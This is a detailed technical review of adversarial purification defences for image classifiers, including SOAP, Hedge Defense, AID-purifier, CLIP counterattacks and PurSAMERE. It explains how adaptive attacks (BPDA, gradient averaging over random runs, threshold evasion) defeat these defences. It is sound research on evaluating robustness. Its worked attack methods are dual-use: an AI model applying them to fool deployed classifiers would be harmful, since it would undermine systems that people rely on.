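The convolutional MNIST network resisted some PGD attacks even before purification, while an ordinary one scored 0%. Shi and colleagues credit the joint training, but the training digits also carried heavy Gaussian noise, which may have helped. On CIFAR-100, which has images like CIFAR-10's but in a hundred classes, purification with label consistency lowered a Wide-ResNet-28's clean accuracy from 74.04% to 61.01%.

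SOAP did better against the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which look for short perturbations. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with label consistency, it raised accuracy under Carlini–Wagner from 0% to 73.95%. Such attacks tend to stop just past the decision boundary, where a small change is enough to restore the label. The weaker result on the Wide-ResNet trained for label consistency supports this explanation. That network resisted DeepFool so well that the attack needed longer perturbations, and accuracy after purification was only 60.56%.

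Shi and colleagues compared SOAP with PGD adversarial training, which reached 42.11% accuracy under PGD and 74.23% on clean images with the same architecture. They present SOAP as about ten points more accurate under PGD and as needing much less computation to train. But the attack targeted the entire defence only for the adversarially trained network, as in the earlier comparison with total-variation denoising.

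### An attack on both losses

Shi and colleagues saw that objection coming and built an attack that takes the side task into account. It looks for an image x′ within the attack budget that maximises

L_cls(x′, y) − β · L_aux(x′)

This is the ordinary PGD attack when β is zero. If β is positive, the attacker also wants the misclassified image to have a low loss on the side task, which would leave the purifier little to reduce. Athalye and colleagues had a similar aim when they attacked Defense-GAN with images that its generator could produce.

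The attack did not work. As β increased, accuracy after purification rose for reconstruction and label consistency and stayed about the same for rotation prediction. A negative β, which makes the attacker disrupt the side task as well, also weakened the attack. Shi and colleagues explain that the auxiliary term obscures the gradient of the classification loss. They conclude that an attacker cannot straightforwardly benefit from knowing about the defence.

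The signed step needlessly worsens this conflict. Suppose that at some pixel the classification loss has a gradient of +3 and β times the auxiliary loss has a gradient of +5. The combined gradient is 3 − 5 = −2, its sign is −1, and the pixel takes a full step in the direction that lowers the classification loss. An attacker who combines the two goals this way uses much of the budget working against the main one, misclassification.

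There is a deeper problem with the objective, which is that the purified image appears nowhere in it. If P stands for the purifier, a successful attack on the defended system has to maximise

L_cls(P(x′), y)

An image with a high auxiliary loss may well stay misclassified after purification, as 3,771 out of 10,000 did at every budget. The combined objective penalises such images and steers the search away from them, so that objective's failure is weak evidence of how many exist.

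ZeroPur allows a direct check of this kind of test because its evaluation includes both kinds of attack. Liu and colleagues first combined the classification loss with a term that makes an image and its blurred copy look alike to the classifier. They tried weights from 0 to 10,000 for this term, found the attack strongest at 0, and concluded that an attacker had little reason to account for the defence. But they also ran forty steps of BPDA, which reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 39.48%, compared with 69.62% under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks. The combined loss had missed some thirty points of vulnerability, and they concede in their conclusion that the method is less effective against strong adaptive attacks.

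### A warning sign in the original results

SOAP's results hint that the attacks used to test it were too weak. PGD took twenty steps and FGSM took one, so PGD should do at least as much damage. Without purification, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 0.15% under PGD, compared with 22.81% under FGSM. With purification, accuracy was slightly higher under PGD (51.42%) than under FGSM (51.02%).

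A difference of 0.4 points could be chance, but FGSM was the stronger attack in six of the eight CIFAR configurations that Shi and colleagues tested with the selected budget, and on CIFAR-100 the gap reached six points (31.40% against 37.53%, for a Wide-ResNet with label consistency). Athalye and colleagues list one-step attacks beating iterative ones among the signs that a defence obscures its gradients. Twenty steps can reach any example that one step can, so if the longer attack does worse, its search is failing.

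The search was flawed because it optimised perturbations against the unpurified network, while the system under test included the purifier. As with total-variation denoising, perturbations fitted closely to the unpurified network evidently lost more of their effect than FGSM's cruder ones did.

### Gradients along the purifier's path

Croce and colleagues also noticed the reversal. As a check before attacking the whole system, they computed FGSM perturbations on the static model and passed them to the purifier. Accuracy was 54.5%, close enough to the published 51.0% to suggest that they were testing the same defence under the same conditions.

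It is hard to get a useful gradient through SOAP because the purifier consists of signed steps. If a pixel of the received image shifts by a tiny amount, all the signs inside the purifier stay the same, and the purified pixel shifts by the same amount (unless it has reached black or full brightness). The identity, BPDA's usual stand-in for a purifier, is therefore the true derivative almost everywhere. But it predicts the effect of an attack poorly, because an attacker changes thousands of values by whole grey levels. Some of the signs then flip, and each flip moves a purified pixel by up to eight levels. A different one of the eleven budgets may also have the lowest loss, in which case SOAP returns the image purified with that budget instead.

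Croce and colleagues dealt with this by using more than the final image. The purifier passes through a series of intermediate images z₁, z₂, …, z_K on its way to the result. They took the gradient of the classification loss at each of these and averaged:

(1/K) · Σ ∇L_cls(z_k, y)

They fed this average to Auto-PGD, a version of the PGD attack that sets its step size automatically. Averaging probably gives the attack a steadier direction. The early images are close to what the attacker controls, and the later ones are close to what the classifier finally sees. If a perturbation does harm all along the path, its effect should depend less on exactly where the purifier stops.

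Accuracy fell to 3.7%, compared with 0.0% for the static model, so purification added only 3.7 points against this attacker. If clean accuracy is the 84.07% that Shi and colleagues reported, residual attack success rises from 38.8% to 95.6%. This increase requires only a better gradient, with the same budget of 8/255.

The logit-guided denoiser had failed in the same way in 2018. SOAP recomputes its correction for every image, which made the attacker's gradient harder to find but did not prevent the failure. The two experiments used different images and classifiers, so their results cannot be used to rank the defences. In both cases, though, a loss measured inside the classifier gave little protection once an attacker could account for the defence's response, whether the defence was a learned denoiser or an iterative purifier.

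SOAP's remaining robustness also requires much more computation at test time. Croce and colleagues measured an inference time 518 times that of the static model, whereas Shi and colleagues call the added computation "practically negligible per sample". Croce and colleagues count 5 × 11 × 2 forward and backward passes for each image, from five steps at each of eleven budgets, with the factor of two presumably for the image and its flipped copy.

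Not all later papers have adopted the new figure. *Adversarial purification with the manifold hypothesis* lists SOAP among the purifiers that BPDA can defeat. The 2026 version of ZeroPur still reports 66.62% for SOAP on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, apparently because the attack ran on the classifier alone. AutoAttack is stronger than plain PGD against an undefended network, yet SOAP's accuracy is 15 points higher under AutoAttack than under the original PGD attack, a reversal already visible in the 2021 results.

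## Purifiers added to already robust classifiers

SOAP started from a network that misclassified almost every attacked image, so even its final accuracy of 3.7% was an improvement. Other purifiers start from a classifier that adversarial training has already made robust. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, such a classifier can keep an accuracy of 50–65% without a purifier, so adding one is only worthwhile if it raises that accuracy. Croce and colleagues made this comparison for nine defences that run an optimisation or other iterative procedure at test time. Five were built on a robust static model, and none of the five improved on it. Four of those five are purifiers that take signed gradient steps on the pixels.

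### Four losses for the same kind of step

Hedge Defense comes from Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*. It adds up the classifier's loss over all C possible labels and raises the total:

maximise Σ_c L(f(x + δ), c), with every value of δ between −8/255 and 8/255

The search takes 20 steps of 4/255 from a random start. The sum is smallest when the classifier gives every label the same probability, so raising it pushes the image towards a more confident prediction. The defence relies on the true label gaining that confidence. Wu and colleagues expect false labels to lose probability first, because adversarial training flattens the loss around the true label but leaves it steep for the others.

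The Hedge Defense paper illustrates this with a classifier that has a single input value. Suppose the true label is "+" above 0 and "−" below it, but training has put the boundary at 2. An attacker who can change the input by up to 8 moves a "+" example from 9 to 1, which the classifier labels "−". The slopes of the two class scores change at 0, the true boundary, so the hedge step moves the example from 1 back to 9 and the label is right again. The purifier helps here because the slopes contain information about the true boundary that the classifier's labels do not reflect. A real network's slopes may or may not contain such information. On a network without adversarial training, accuracy under PGD was 0% both with and without Hedge Defense.

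Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, take the label ŷ that the classifier predicts for the received image and make the classifier more confident in it:

minimise L(f(x + γ), ŷ)

The "anti-adversary layer" starts from the unchanged input and takes two signed steps of 0.15. The published algorithm has no projection. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each step is about 38 grey levels, so the two together may move a value nearly ten times as far as the attacker can.

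The method in *Adversarial Attacks Are Reversible With Natural Supervision*, called contrastive reversal here, adds a small two-layer network on top of the classifier's features and trains it on clean images. Its contrastive loss is low when two altered views of one image have features that are similar to each other but different from those of other images. To lower this loss, the purifier takes 40 projected gradient steps on the received image, using two or four altered views of it. As with SOAP, the premise is that an attack on the label also disturbs the self-supervised task.

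Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021), in *AID-Purifier*, train a discriminator to tell attacked images from clean ones, using activations from two layers of the classifier. At test time, ten projected gradient steps change the image so that the discriminator's score for "attacked" falls:

minimise g(x + δ), with δ inside the purification budget

### Accuracy against the static model

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 8/255, and inference time as a multiple of the static model's.

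| Purifier | Steps | Originally reported | Re-evaluated | Static model | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | 20 | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary layer | 2 | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Contrastive reversal | 40 | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| AID-purifier | 10 | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |

The rows use different classifiers, so they can't be used to rank the purifiers. Only comparisons within a row are fair, and the purifier does not perform better in any of them.

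Croce and colleagues conclude that three of the four purifiers weaken the classifier. The evidence is strongest for AID-purifier, which lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. The Hedge Defense test used 1,000 images, so a loss of two points is a net difference of 20 images. On two other robust classifiers, Hedge Defense left accuracy almost unchanged (59.2% with and without it on one, 45.2% against 45.0% on the other). The finding that the purifiers bring no gain is more secure, because a stronger attack on the full defence could only lower the re-evaluated figures.

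A purifier can plausibly do harm. With Hedge Defense in place, the attacker controls eight grey levels directly and may also be able to steer the purifier's eight harmfully. Croce and colleagues add that purification can turn a correct label into a wrong one, most easily when an attack has already pushed the image close to the decision boundary.

### Attacked images that carried no attack

Part of the original gains came from a detail of the attack software, AutoAttack, which was built to measure static models. It returns the original image if it fails to fool the classifier or if the classifier was already wrong. This doesn't change a static model's score, but it greatly affects the result when a researcher runs the attack on the static model and then feeds the resulting images to a purifier.

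The classifier used in the Hedge Defense row labels 89.5% of clean images correctly and 63.2% under AutoAttack. Out of 1,000 test images, about 105 are misclassified before the attack and 632 resist it, so the AutoAttack software returns about 737 unaltered, and only about 263 carry a perturbation. The purifier can match the static model by leaving the 632 alone, and each of the 263 that it corrects is a gain. The test includes no images that an attack has moved close to the decision boundary but not across it.

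Croce and colleagues repeated the test with software that always returns the most harmful perturbation it has found, even when the attack fails. They then attacked the purifier and classifier together.

| Robust accuracy | Hedge Defense | Contrastive reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Static model | 63.0% | 59.4% |
| With purifier, oblivious attack, failed attacks returned as clean images | 69.2% | 67.0% |
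| With purifier, oblivious attack, every image perturbed | 65.9% | 63.9% |
| With purifier, adaptive attack | 61.1% | 58.4% |

The unaltered images account for about three points of apparent robustness in each column. The attacker's ignorance of the purifier accounts for about five more. (Hedge Defense scores 61.0% if an image counts as lost when either the oblivious or the adaptive attack fools it.)

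The original results showed a sign of this. Contrastive reversal scored 67.8% under AutoAttack, but 64.6% under 50 steps of PGD and 63.8% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks with many restarts, so it should have lowered the score more than either single attack did.

Wu and colleagues had partly allowed for such effects. In their abstract, they report that their best classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 66.16% to 72.66%. They also ran nine attacks and counted an image as misclassified if any of them succeeded, and by that measure accuracy rose from 66.15% to 68.61%. The 65.7% in the first table is the same worst-case measure for a smaller classifier.

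Their tables also show that some attacks are easy to undo. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so its images lie just across the decision boundary. Adding random noise raised the ordinary network's accuracy under FAB from 0.04% to 84.37%. The same noise did not improve accuracy under PGD, which fools that network every time.

### Random starts and averaged gradients

Wu and colleagues did attack their own defence. One attack added a defensive step after each attack step, which weakened the attack so much that accuracy rose above 80%. Another was in effect BPDA, with the identity replacing the defence on the backward pass. It lowered accuracy only from 66.38% to 65.78%, and they reported that the defence had survived.

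That attack did not account for the random start. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients of four runs and used Auto-PGD with a loss that targets several wrong labels in turn. To save time, they ran only five hedge steps while computing the perturbations, then tested them on the full 20-step defence. On a classifier from the same source, accuracy was 59.6% with the defence and 59.2% for the static model.

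For contrastive reversal, they averaged over 16 runs. When they instead fixed the random seed, so that the attacker faced the same purifier every time, accuracy was 56.4%. The remaining randomness therefore added two percentage points to accuracy, but even with it the system was less accurate than the static model.

The loss in contrastive reversal compares the received image with other images, which the released code took from the same batch, where every image had been attacked. Croce and colleagues built a version that used a separate set of comparison images hidden from the attacker. It brought no gain over the static model, even under an oblivious attack. The original gain seems to have depended on the other attacked images in the batch, which a deployed system could not count on receiving.

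### A purifier that keeps every label

The anti-adversary layer fails because it strengthens whatever label the classifier already predicts, right or wrong. Apart from rare numerical errors caused by the large steps, the decision boundary does not move, so a perturbation that fools the static model also fools the defended one. Auto-PGD images generated against the static model reduced the accuracy of both models to 63.7%.

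The layer pushes the classifier's confidence in the true label close to 100% nearly everywhere. Gradient attacks and many black-box attacks work by tracking small decreases in that confidence, so the layer leaves them with no slope to follow.

Alfarra and colleagues recognise that, in the worst case, robustness can fall to that of the static model, but no lower. They argue that the worst case may matter little in practice, since commercial services often reveal only their predictions, and that robustness to black-box attacks can be the basis for choosing between two classifiers that are equally robust in the worst case. They support this with a theorem about SimBA, a black-box attack that tries raising and lowering one pixel value slightly and keeps whichever change increases the loss more. If the layer changes the same value by at least as much as the attack does, SimBA never makes progress.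 If the layer changes it by half as much, the attack needs about twice as many queries when the steps are small. The theorem assumes that the layer changes the same value as the attack, but a real layer has no information about which value that is.

Alfarra and colleagues' practical argument fails against an attacker who ignores confidence. RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label, reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the layer, using 10,000 queries per image. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried attacks that use only the label, but measured 86.0% for both systems, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%. Croce and colleagues take that as a sign that those attacks were misapplied or stopped too early.

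Even 66.6% overestimates robustness. Wu and colleagues measured 60.5% under AutoAttack for what appears to be the same static model. That figure should also apply to the defended system, since the layer does not change the labels.

### AID-purifier's gain on house numbers

One AID-purifier result looks like a real improvement. It was on SVHN, a collection of house-number digits from street photographs, with an attack budget of 12/255.

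| Robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | CIFAR-100 at 8/255 | SVHN at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 49.3% | 23.3% | 10.5% |
| With purifier, oblivious attack | 56.0% | 32.3% | 62.0% |
| With purifier, adaptive attack | 43.8% | 18.2% | 29.1% |

Against an adaptive attacker, the purifier lost at least five points of accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets but gained almost 19 on SVHN. Running the attack on SVHN for 1,000 steps with ten restarts cut the purifier's accuracy further, to 25.0%.

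The static SVHN model was unusually poor. The original evaluation reported that the purifier raised its clean accuracy by 22 points, which would hardly be possible with a well-trained digit classifier. Croce and colleagues found that standard adversarial training gives more than 40% robust accuracy and 86% clean accuracy on the same data. The purifier therefore compensated for some of the model's poor training, but it fell well short of what better training achieves and required 40 times as much computation at inference (as measured on CIFAR-10).

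Comparing a purifier with its underlying static model is therefore necessary, but that model is sometimes too easy to beat. In the same study, a score-based purifier raised a classifier's accuracy under attack from 0% to 33.7%. This is a real gain, but it is about half of what the best adversarially trained networks achieve without a purifier.

Hwang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which combined the classification loss with the discriminator's score. Like the similar attack on SOAP, it did no more damage than the oblivious attack.

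### How to test such a defence

Croce and colleagues' recommendations follow closely from these failures. A tester should first transfer both successful and unsuccessful perturbations from the static model and other robust classifiers. The next step is to run black-box attacks, including one that uses confidence scores, such as Square, and one that uses only labels, such as RayS. A large gap between their results, as with the anti-adversary layer, suggests that the defence masks its scores.

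The tester should then attack the complete defence with exact gradients wherever possible, using several losses and restarts. If those gradients vanish or do not exist, BPDA can replace the purifier with the identity or, as in the attack on SOAP, use the intermediate images along the purifier's path. If the defence is random, the tester should average over runs or fix the seed. Every defence also needs an attack designed for it, which should do more damage than an oblivious one. If it does less, as in the original tests of contrastive reversal and AID-purifier, the attack is flawed.

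They still consider the approach promising because a defence that optimises at test time can adapt to each input, whereas a static model uses the same weights for all of them. Such methods have already helped classifiers cope with natural changes like image corruption. They also suggest that the extra computation might become an advantage if it forces the attacker to use even more.

Their own attack on Hedge Defense took 250 steps per image, with four runs of a five-step purifier at each step. That is roughly 6,000 forward and backward passes, compared with 250 for the same attack on the static model. The attacker's computation rose about 24-fold and the defender's 46-fold. The defender also has to purify every image that arrives, while the attacker spends computation only on the images worth attacking.

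### Descending with the true label

*Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (Yeh, Yu and Lu, 2025) follows up the suggestion about cost. It also reports an experiment that isolates what these purifiers lack. Yeh, Yu and Lu modified CIFAR-10 training images using PGD with its sign reversed, to lower an undefended ResNet-18's classification loss on the true labels.

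| Steps down the true-label loss | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 95.16% | 89.94% | 98.56% | 99.63% | 99.96% |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.18% | 6.18% | 83.64% | 96.78% | 99.86% |

Five gradient steps on a loss that uses the true label make an undefended classifier almost immune to adversarial examples, so the steps are adequate. The purifiers above gain nothing, although all of them take at least five steps except the anti-adversary layer, which takes two. The weakness must therefore lie in the losses they use in place of the one based on the true label.

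Yeh and colleagues try to learn the missing direction by training a network to turn an attacked image into the clean image moved K steps further down its true-label loss. This makes the network a guided denoiser trained to overcorrect, which the logit-guided denoiser of 2018 did without such training. Compared with a network trained to restore the clean image exactly, one extra step raised accuracy from 73.1% to 86.1% under an oblivious PGD attack and from 47.4% to 56.3% under BPDA. Too much overcorrection does harm, as seven extra steps lowered accuracy under the oblivious attack to 56.2%.

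The BPDA result is encouraging, but BPDA with a crude stand-in is a weaker test than differentiating through the trained network directly, which an attacker can normally do, as in the 2018 attack on the guided denoiser. The full version of the defence adds diffusion models, partly to increase the computation needed for exact gradients.

### One step away from the predicted label

Tang and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Overfitting Does Matter*, reverse the anti-adversary idea by taking a single step of 8/255 that lowers the classifier's confidence in its predicted label. The step may restore the correct label if the prediction is wrong, but it is an FGSM attack on the image if the prediction is right.

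An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how purification can harm an already robust classifier. An adversarially trained network labelled 8,492 test images correctly, but PGD made it mislabel 2,908 of them. Perturbing each attacked image again to change its predicted label restored the right answer for 1,928 of those, but also caused errors on 2,551 of the 5,584 images that had withstood PGD, so the network would have ended up with 623 fewer correct labels.

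Tang and Zhang avoid this by training the network on FGSM images until it overfits to them, so that the purifier's own step rarely changes a correct label. Other researchers treat such overfitting as a failure of adversarial training, because the network resists FGSM and almost nothing else. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were as follows.

| | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
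| Without the purifying step | 86.33% | 94.41% | 0.18% |
| With the purifying step | 86.25% | 61.41% | 79.06% |

The 79% comes from images evidently computed on the unpurified network. As with SOAP, the table also shows a sign of a weak test, since one-step FGSM does far more damage than 20 steps of PGD, and 100 steps do slightly less than 20 (80.5%). Tang and Zhang explain that FGSM does more damage because its images are usually still classified correctly, so the purifier moves them further in the harmful direction and in effect completes a perturbation of 16/255. An adaptive attacker can search for more images of this kind.

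A related defence studied by Croce and colleagues also combined a network that resisted only weak attacks with a single purifying step. Its reported accuracy was 65.1%. Running Auto-PGD through the whole defence reduced this to 12.6%, compared with 7.7% for the static model.

### Counterattacks for CLIP

Recent work applies the same steps to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and compares it with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". This lets it classify images into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognise. But PGD with a budget of just 1/255 cut its average accuracy over 16 data sets from 61.5% to 2.7%.

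Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, purify the image by driving its embedding f(x) as far as possible from where it started:

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, with every value of δ between −4/255 and 4/255

The loss needs no label and favours no particular direction. Its rationale is an observation called false stability. A little random noise moved the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean images, as if the attack had put them in an unusually flat region. The defence uses this difference to detect attacks. It adds random noise and measures how far the embedding moves relative to its length. If this ratio is at least 0.2, the defence stops there. Otherwise it takes two gradient steps and returns a weighted average of the perturbations along the way, giving the later ones the most weight.

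The CLIP measurements are compatible with Wu and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding that noise easily undoes attacks. Noise undid attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, but it hardly affected PGD, the attack used in the CLIP measurements.

The attacker in these tests knew CLIP's weights but not the purifier. The averages over the 16 data sets were:

| Defence | Clean | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
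|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Random noise | 61.6% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Anti-adversary | 57.4% | 12.0% | 0.5% |
| Hedge Defense | 56.6% | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| Counterattack | 59.8% | 39.2% | 20.6% |

(The clean figures are from the tests at 1/255. Against the stronger attack the counterattack took five steps, and its clean accuracy fell to 56.0%.)

At 1/255, the counterattack cut residual attack success from about 96% to 34%. The average doesn't show that accuracy on unattacked images fell sharply on some datasets. On ImageNet, it fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five.

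The anti-adversary row looks odd, since that method should not change any labels. The results varied slightly between runs, which suggests that this version had a random start. On a network as sensitive as CLIP, a coarse signed step can also overshoot and change the label.

The gain also depends on the choice of static model. Xing and colleagues also placed the counterattack in front of three adversarially trained versions of CLIP. For two of them, accuracy at 1/255 rose by only 2.5 and 2.1 points, from 26.5% and 28.8%. Hedge Defense had shown gains of about that size on robust CIFAR-10 classifiers before anyone attacked it properly. The third version, FARE, gained 13.9 points from a starting accuracy of 20.0%.

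Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can circumvent test-time defences, and outline one against their own. The attacker would approximate the counterattack by a single gradient step from a random start and run PGD through that step and the classifier together. Xing and colleagues write that this attack may break the defence, but do not report accuracy under it.

An attacker who knows the detector's threshold could also look for a misclassified image whose embedding moves by more than 0.2 under noise. The defence would then treat the image as clean and add only the noise, which protected just 3.9% of images.

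## Searching a small ball for a well-reconstructed image: PurSAMERE

SOAP, Hedge Defense and the CLIP counterattack all compute their loss from the classifier or from a side task that shares its layers, so an attack on the classifier can also distort the loss that guides purification. Other purifiers use a separate network, trained without labels to model ordinary images. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) searches a small region around the received image for a picture that such a network can reconstruct well. The purifier is deterministic, so its measured accuracy does not depend on how well an attacker guesses random draws.

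### The score and the best denoiser

Let p_σ be the density of images with Gaussian noise of size σ added to every pixel value. The score is the gradient of its logarithm:

s(y; σ) = ∇ log p_σ(y)

This is the uphill direction that a denoiser's correction follows under Tweedie's formula. The formula is exact for the best denoiser, the one with the lowest average squared error. Its output is the average of all the clean images X that could have produced the noisy image y, weighted by their probabilities:

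E[X | y] = y + σ² · s(y; σ)

For example, suppose a pixel's clean values follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 10. The noisy values then have a mean of 100 and a variance of 200. At y = 120 the score is −20/200 = −0.1, and the formula gives 120 − 100 × 0.1 = 110. This best guess is halfway between the noisy value and the mean because the noise and the natural spread are equally large.

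The formula needs only the density of the noisy data. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes how geneticists use it to correct overestimated gene effects without knowing how the true effects are distributed. With images, researchers use the formula in reverse. They train a network to remove noise, then divide its correction by σ² to estimate the score.

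### Ten steps along the score

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, built a purifier that follows the score. Earlier purifiers of this family typically needed more than 1,000 random steps per image. Theirs adds Gaussian noise of about 64 grey levels to the received image and then takes ten steps:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + α · s(xₜ₋₁)

The noise should drown out the much smaller perturbation and make the image resemble those the network learned to denoise. The purifier has no projection, so it has no purification budget. It repeats the process ten times with fresh noise and averages the classifier's probabilities.

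On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy was 86.1%, and accuracy under the strongest attack Yoon and colleagues ran, BPDA with EOT, was 69.7%. Croce and colleagues noted that the purifier consists of ordinary network passes, so an attacker can compute its gradient exactly instead of approximating it with BPDA. They averaged exact gradients over 200 runs at each of ten Auto-PGD steps, which reduced accuracy to 33.7% on 1,000 images and raised residual attack success from 19% to 61%.

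Yoon and colleagues had also tested a version without noise, which makes the purifier deterministic. Its accuracy was 76.9% under BPDA but only 47.6% under SPSA, which estimates the gradient by making small random changes to the image and comparing the resulting losses. SPSA was the stronger attack even though it doesn't use the network's weights, so BPDA's use of the identity was evidently a poor approximation to the purifier's gradient.

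### The expected reconstruction error

Hoang and colleagues object that following the score only leads to a point where the score is zero. The score is zero at a density peak, but also at the bottom of a trough and at a saddle point, which is a peak in some directions and a trough in others. For example, if a one-dimensional density has two equal peaks, at 0.25 and 0.75, then by symmetry the score is also zero at 0.5, the least probable point between them. A learned score can also be zero where the true score is not.

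The objection is weaker for troughs than for the other cases, because a step along the score leads uphill, away from the trough. Near a saddle point, however, the steps become very short, and Yoon and colleagues' purifier stops early when the score's norm is small enough.

PurSAMERE instead adds noise to a candidate image x, denoises the result and measures how far it lies from x. The average over many draws of noise is the expected reconstruction error:

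R(x; σ) = E‖x − D(x + σΞ)‖² / σ²

Here Ξ is Gaussian noise of size 1 and D is the denoiser given by Tweedie's formula. Near a peak, the denoiser pulls the noisy copies back towards x, which keeps the error small. In a trough it pulls them away from x towards the surrounding peaks. For small σ, Hoang and colleagues derive the approximation

R ≈ d + σ²‖s‖² + 2σ² · tr(∇s)

where d is the number of pixel values. The second term is smallest where the score vanishes. The third adds up the curvature of the log-density over all directions, which is negative at a peak and positive in a trough. If the two peaks in the example are bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1 and σ is 0.01, R is about 0.98 at each peak and 1.10 at the trough, so R separates points that the score alone does not.

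Because the third term is a sum, it can still be low at a saddle point that curves downwards in most directions and slightly upwards in one. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the term favours peaks but does not guarantee one.

### One update inside the ball

The purifier looks for the image x that solves

minimise over x: max R(x + e; σ) over all e with ‖e‖₂ ≤ ρ_s, subject to ‖x − z‖₂ ≤ ρ

where z is the received image and ρ is the purification radius, an ℓ2 purification budget. The inner maximum is the worst reconstruction error within a distance ρ_s of x. A narrow dip in R therefore does not count as a good solution, because the error just outside it is high. Mistakes in the learned score can create such dips, and Hoang and colleagues want the search to ignore them. The technique, sharpness-aware minimisation, normally serves to find network weights that small changes do not spoil.

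The score network covers 232 noise levels, and the purifier makes one update at each, from the largest to the smallest:

1. Estimate the gradient of R at the current image from four noise samples.
2. Move a distance of 1.5 up this gradient to approximate the worst nearby point, and clip the result to the valid pixel range.
3. Compute the gradient there, but use it to update the image from before the uphill move.
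4. Project the updated image back into the ball and the pixel range.

If the radius is 3 and an update leaves the image at a distance of 4 from the received one, the projection multiplies every pixel's change by three quarters. The optimiser, Adam, adapts the step size for each pixel value, and its learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The formula in the printed algorithm makes the rate rise, evidently by mistake. With two gradients per update and four noise samples per gradient, one image requires 1,856 forward and backward passes through the score network.

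Four samples give only a rough estimate of an average, so fresh samples would make the output vary slightly from run to run. Hoang and colleagues fix the random seeds, so the same input always gives the same output. In their adaptive attacks, the attacker knows the seeds.

### What the recovery result assumes

Hoang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the image with the lowest R lies close to a density peak, and that the gap shrinks exponentially as σ approaches zero. The proof makes three main assumptions:

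- The score network is piecewise linear, and the boundaries between the pieces do not depend on σ.
- The network's output is the gradient of the logarithm of some density. An ordinary network need not satisfy this exactly.
- Within one piece, that log-density curves downwards in every direction and has its peak well away from the edge. The search also stays away from the edge.

Inside such a piece the curvature is constant, so it doesn't affect where R is lowest. Only the length of the score matters, which is zero at the peak. The small remaining error comes from noise samples that land outside the piece.

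The third assumption is hard to satisfy. The distance from the peak to the edge must exceed σ times the square root of the number of pixel values, and that square root is about 55 for CIFAR-10. Even at the smallest noise level, σ = 0.01, the piece must extend more than 0.55 from the peak in every direction. That is further than the usual ℓ2 attack budget of 0.5, and a large network can have far smaller pieces.

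Hoang and colleagues call the conditions idealised and use the theorem only to support the intuition behind the method. The theorem doesn't cover the inner worst-case step or the estimate from four samples. It also concerns density, not labels, so the recovered peak may belong to the wrong class.

### Accuracy at three radii

The experiments use CIFAR-10 and a Wide-ResNet-28 that Hoang and colleagues trained on both original and purified images. Some of the robustness may therefore come from that training, as with Guo and colleagues' total-variation denoiser. The results tables do not include this classifier without the purifier, so they cannot show how much the purifier adds.

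The first two attacks, an oblivious PGD attack on the classifier and a BPDA attack on the whole defence, ran for 20 steps at 8/255 on all 10,000 test images. Residual attack success is in brackets.

| Purification radius | Clean | Oblivious PGD | BPDA, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% (3.6%) | 48.17% (47.2%) |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% (1.9%) | 63.35% (28.4%) |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% (1.8%) | 69.08% (19.4%) |

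Increasing the radius from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points and raised accuracy under BPDA by 20.9 points. At a radius of 3, the defended system correctly classifies 8,568 of the 10,000 clean images and 6,908 under BPDA, so the attack causes 1,660 additional errors. Accuracy under the oblivious attack fell as the radius grew, so a defender who ran only that test would have chosen the smallest radius, which is the worst of the three against an adaptive attacker.

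Hoang and colleagues describe these radii as two to three times the attack budget, but they mean the ℓ2 budget of 1 used in a later test. A perturbation within 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so for the attacks in this table the radii are only about 1.15 to 1.7 times the largest perturbation these attacks can make. Even a ball of radius 2 contains the clean image, so the extra room must help in some other way, perhaps by letting the purifier move past the clean image to a nearby peak.

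A longer BPDA attack ran for 200 steps on 1,000 images, with the radius set to 3. Clean accuracy on this subset was 84.6%. The ℓ1 norm in the table is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

| Attack budget | Robust accuracy | Residual attack success |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 67.9% | 19.7% |
| ℓ1, 12 | 66.9% | 20.9% |
| ℓ2, 1 | 63.9% | 24.5% |
| Average | 66.23% | 21.7% |

With 1,000 images, each robust accuracy has a sampling error of about three points either way, so the differences between the three norms are barely meaningful.

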